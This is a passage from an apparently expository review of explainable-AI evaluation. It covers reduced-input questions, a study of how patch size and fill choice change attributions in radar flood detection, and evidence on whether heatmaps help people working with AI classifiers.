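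The two readings are partly about different claims. The word "did" is enough to keep the model confident, but this doesn't establish that "did" produced the answer to the full question. A test on complete inputs can separate the two. If changing "Broncos" to "Panthers" leaves the answer the same, the model isn't using the team's name and the low attribution was right. If the answer changes, the model does use the name in the full question, and the reduced question is misleading.

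Both groups also tried to repair the models. Feng and colleagues trained theirs to be uncertain on reduced inputs, which is related to training on masked text. On the paragraph questions, this increased the average length of a reduced question from 2.3 to 5.0 words without lowering accuracy on full questions. Carter and colleagues found that averaging several networks, or randomly dropping pixels during training, partly helped. Both repairs produce a different model, which leaves open how to interpret the original one.

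### Flood detection from radar images

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs and text. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) tests how much the choice of parts and fill matters in satellite radar images, where a fill can have a physical meaning. Water appears dark in these images, so covering an area with dark pixels can make it look like water instead of removing evidence.

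One study trained a standard network to mark flooded areas, using about 450 hand-labelled images from 11 floods, each 512 by 512 pixels. To explain a prediction, it replaced one patch at a time and measured how much the probability of water changed in the rest of the predicted flood area. The patches were either squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, with or without overlap, or SLIC superpixels of matching size. The study also compared five ways of filling the replaced patches.

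Without overlap, an image has 16 of the largest squares, 256 of the medium ones and 4,096 of the smallest. The largest squares received the highest scores, mainly because they covered more of the image. With these squares, a narrow river and its banks also shared a single score. Superpixels followed the river more closely and scored in the same range as squares of similar size.

Changing the fill could reverse the explanation. The table shows results for one group of images, mostly of wide rivers and other large areas of water.

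| Fill | Water | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest value in the image data | weakly supports the prediction | strongly supports it |
| Average background value | supports it | counts against it |
| The patch's own pixels, shuffled | counts against it | supports it |

The network and the images were the same in every row. The other two fills, a random value based on the surroundings and a patch from another image, mostly gave results similar to those from the background average. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute this to how much of the dataset is background. Agreement between several fills is therefore weak evidence when they all insert similar content.

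They then removed regions in order of importance and tracked the overlap between the predicted and actual water, where 1 is a perfect match. If the explanation is faithful, the overlap should fall early. With the darkest fill, it started near 0.8 and fell sharply only after 60% to 95% of the regions had been removed, depending on the kind of scene. With the background average, it fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% on the images in the table, and within the first 10% on scenes with only tiny spots of water. But in three of the five groups of scenes, the rankings made with the background average put background above water and did much worse, with an area under the curve of 0.6 to 0.7.

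The removal test needed its own replacement values for the removed areas. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried random noise, but the network labelled noisy areas as water whatever had been there. So they replaced water with average background and background with average water.

Even a good score could be misleading. Shuffling pixels gave an area of about 0.3 on scenes with narrow rivers or small patches of water, which suggests a faithful explanation, but Schlegel and Hänsch suspect a coincidence. Shuffling a patch that contains a narrow river destroys the boundary between land and water, so the river ranks highly even if the network is reacting to the broken edge.

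The removal tests used only 44 images and one network. The researchers also used relevance scores from the background-average fill to help form the five groups, so differences between groups with that fill partly result from that choice. This doesn't explain why different fills disagree on the same group. Every mask replaced a single patch, so the study can't show whether testing combinations of patches would have made the explanations more consistent.

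### Whether better scores help people

An explanation can pass all these checks and still not help the person who reads it. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested whether heatmaps help people who classify images together with an AI system. The heatmaps' automatic scores correlated poorly with how well the people and the system performed together. On the difficult task of telling dog breeds apart, heatmaps made the people and the system together perform worse than the system alone.

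*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a more recent review of 362 publications, also separates the two questions. It treats tests with people as the best measure of whether explanations help them, but warns that a plausible explanation may not be faithful, and vice versa. When a heatmap looks wrong, people can't reliably tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

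Ratings are a poor measure of usefulness. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation, and that ratings vary with the task and with people's cultural background. Measuring what people do is more informative, as the *Anchors* study did when it asked students to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs.

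If an explanation is meant to help people catch a model's mistakes, one test is to count how many errors they notice with the explanation, without it, and with a random heatmap in its place. If the random heatmap helps as much as the real explanation, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.
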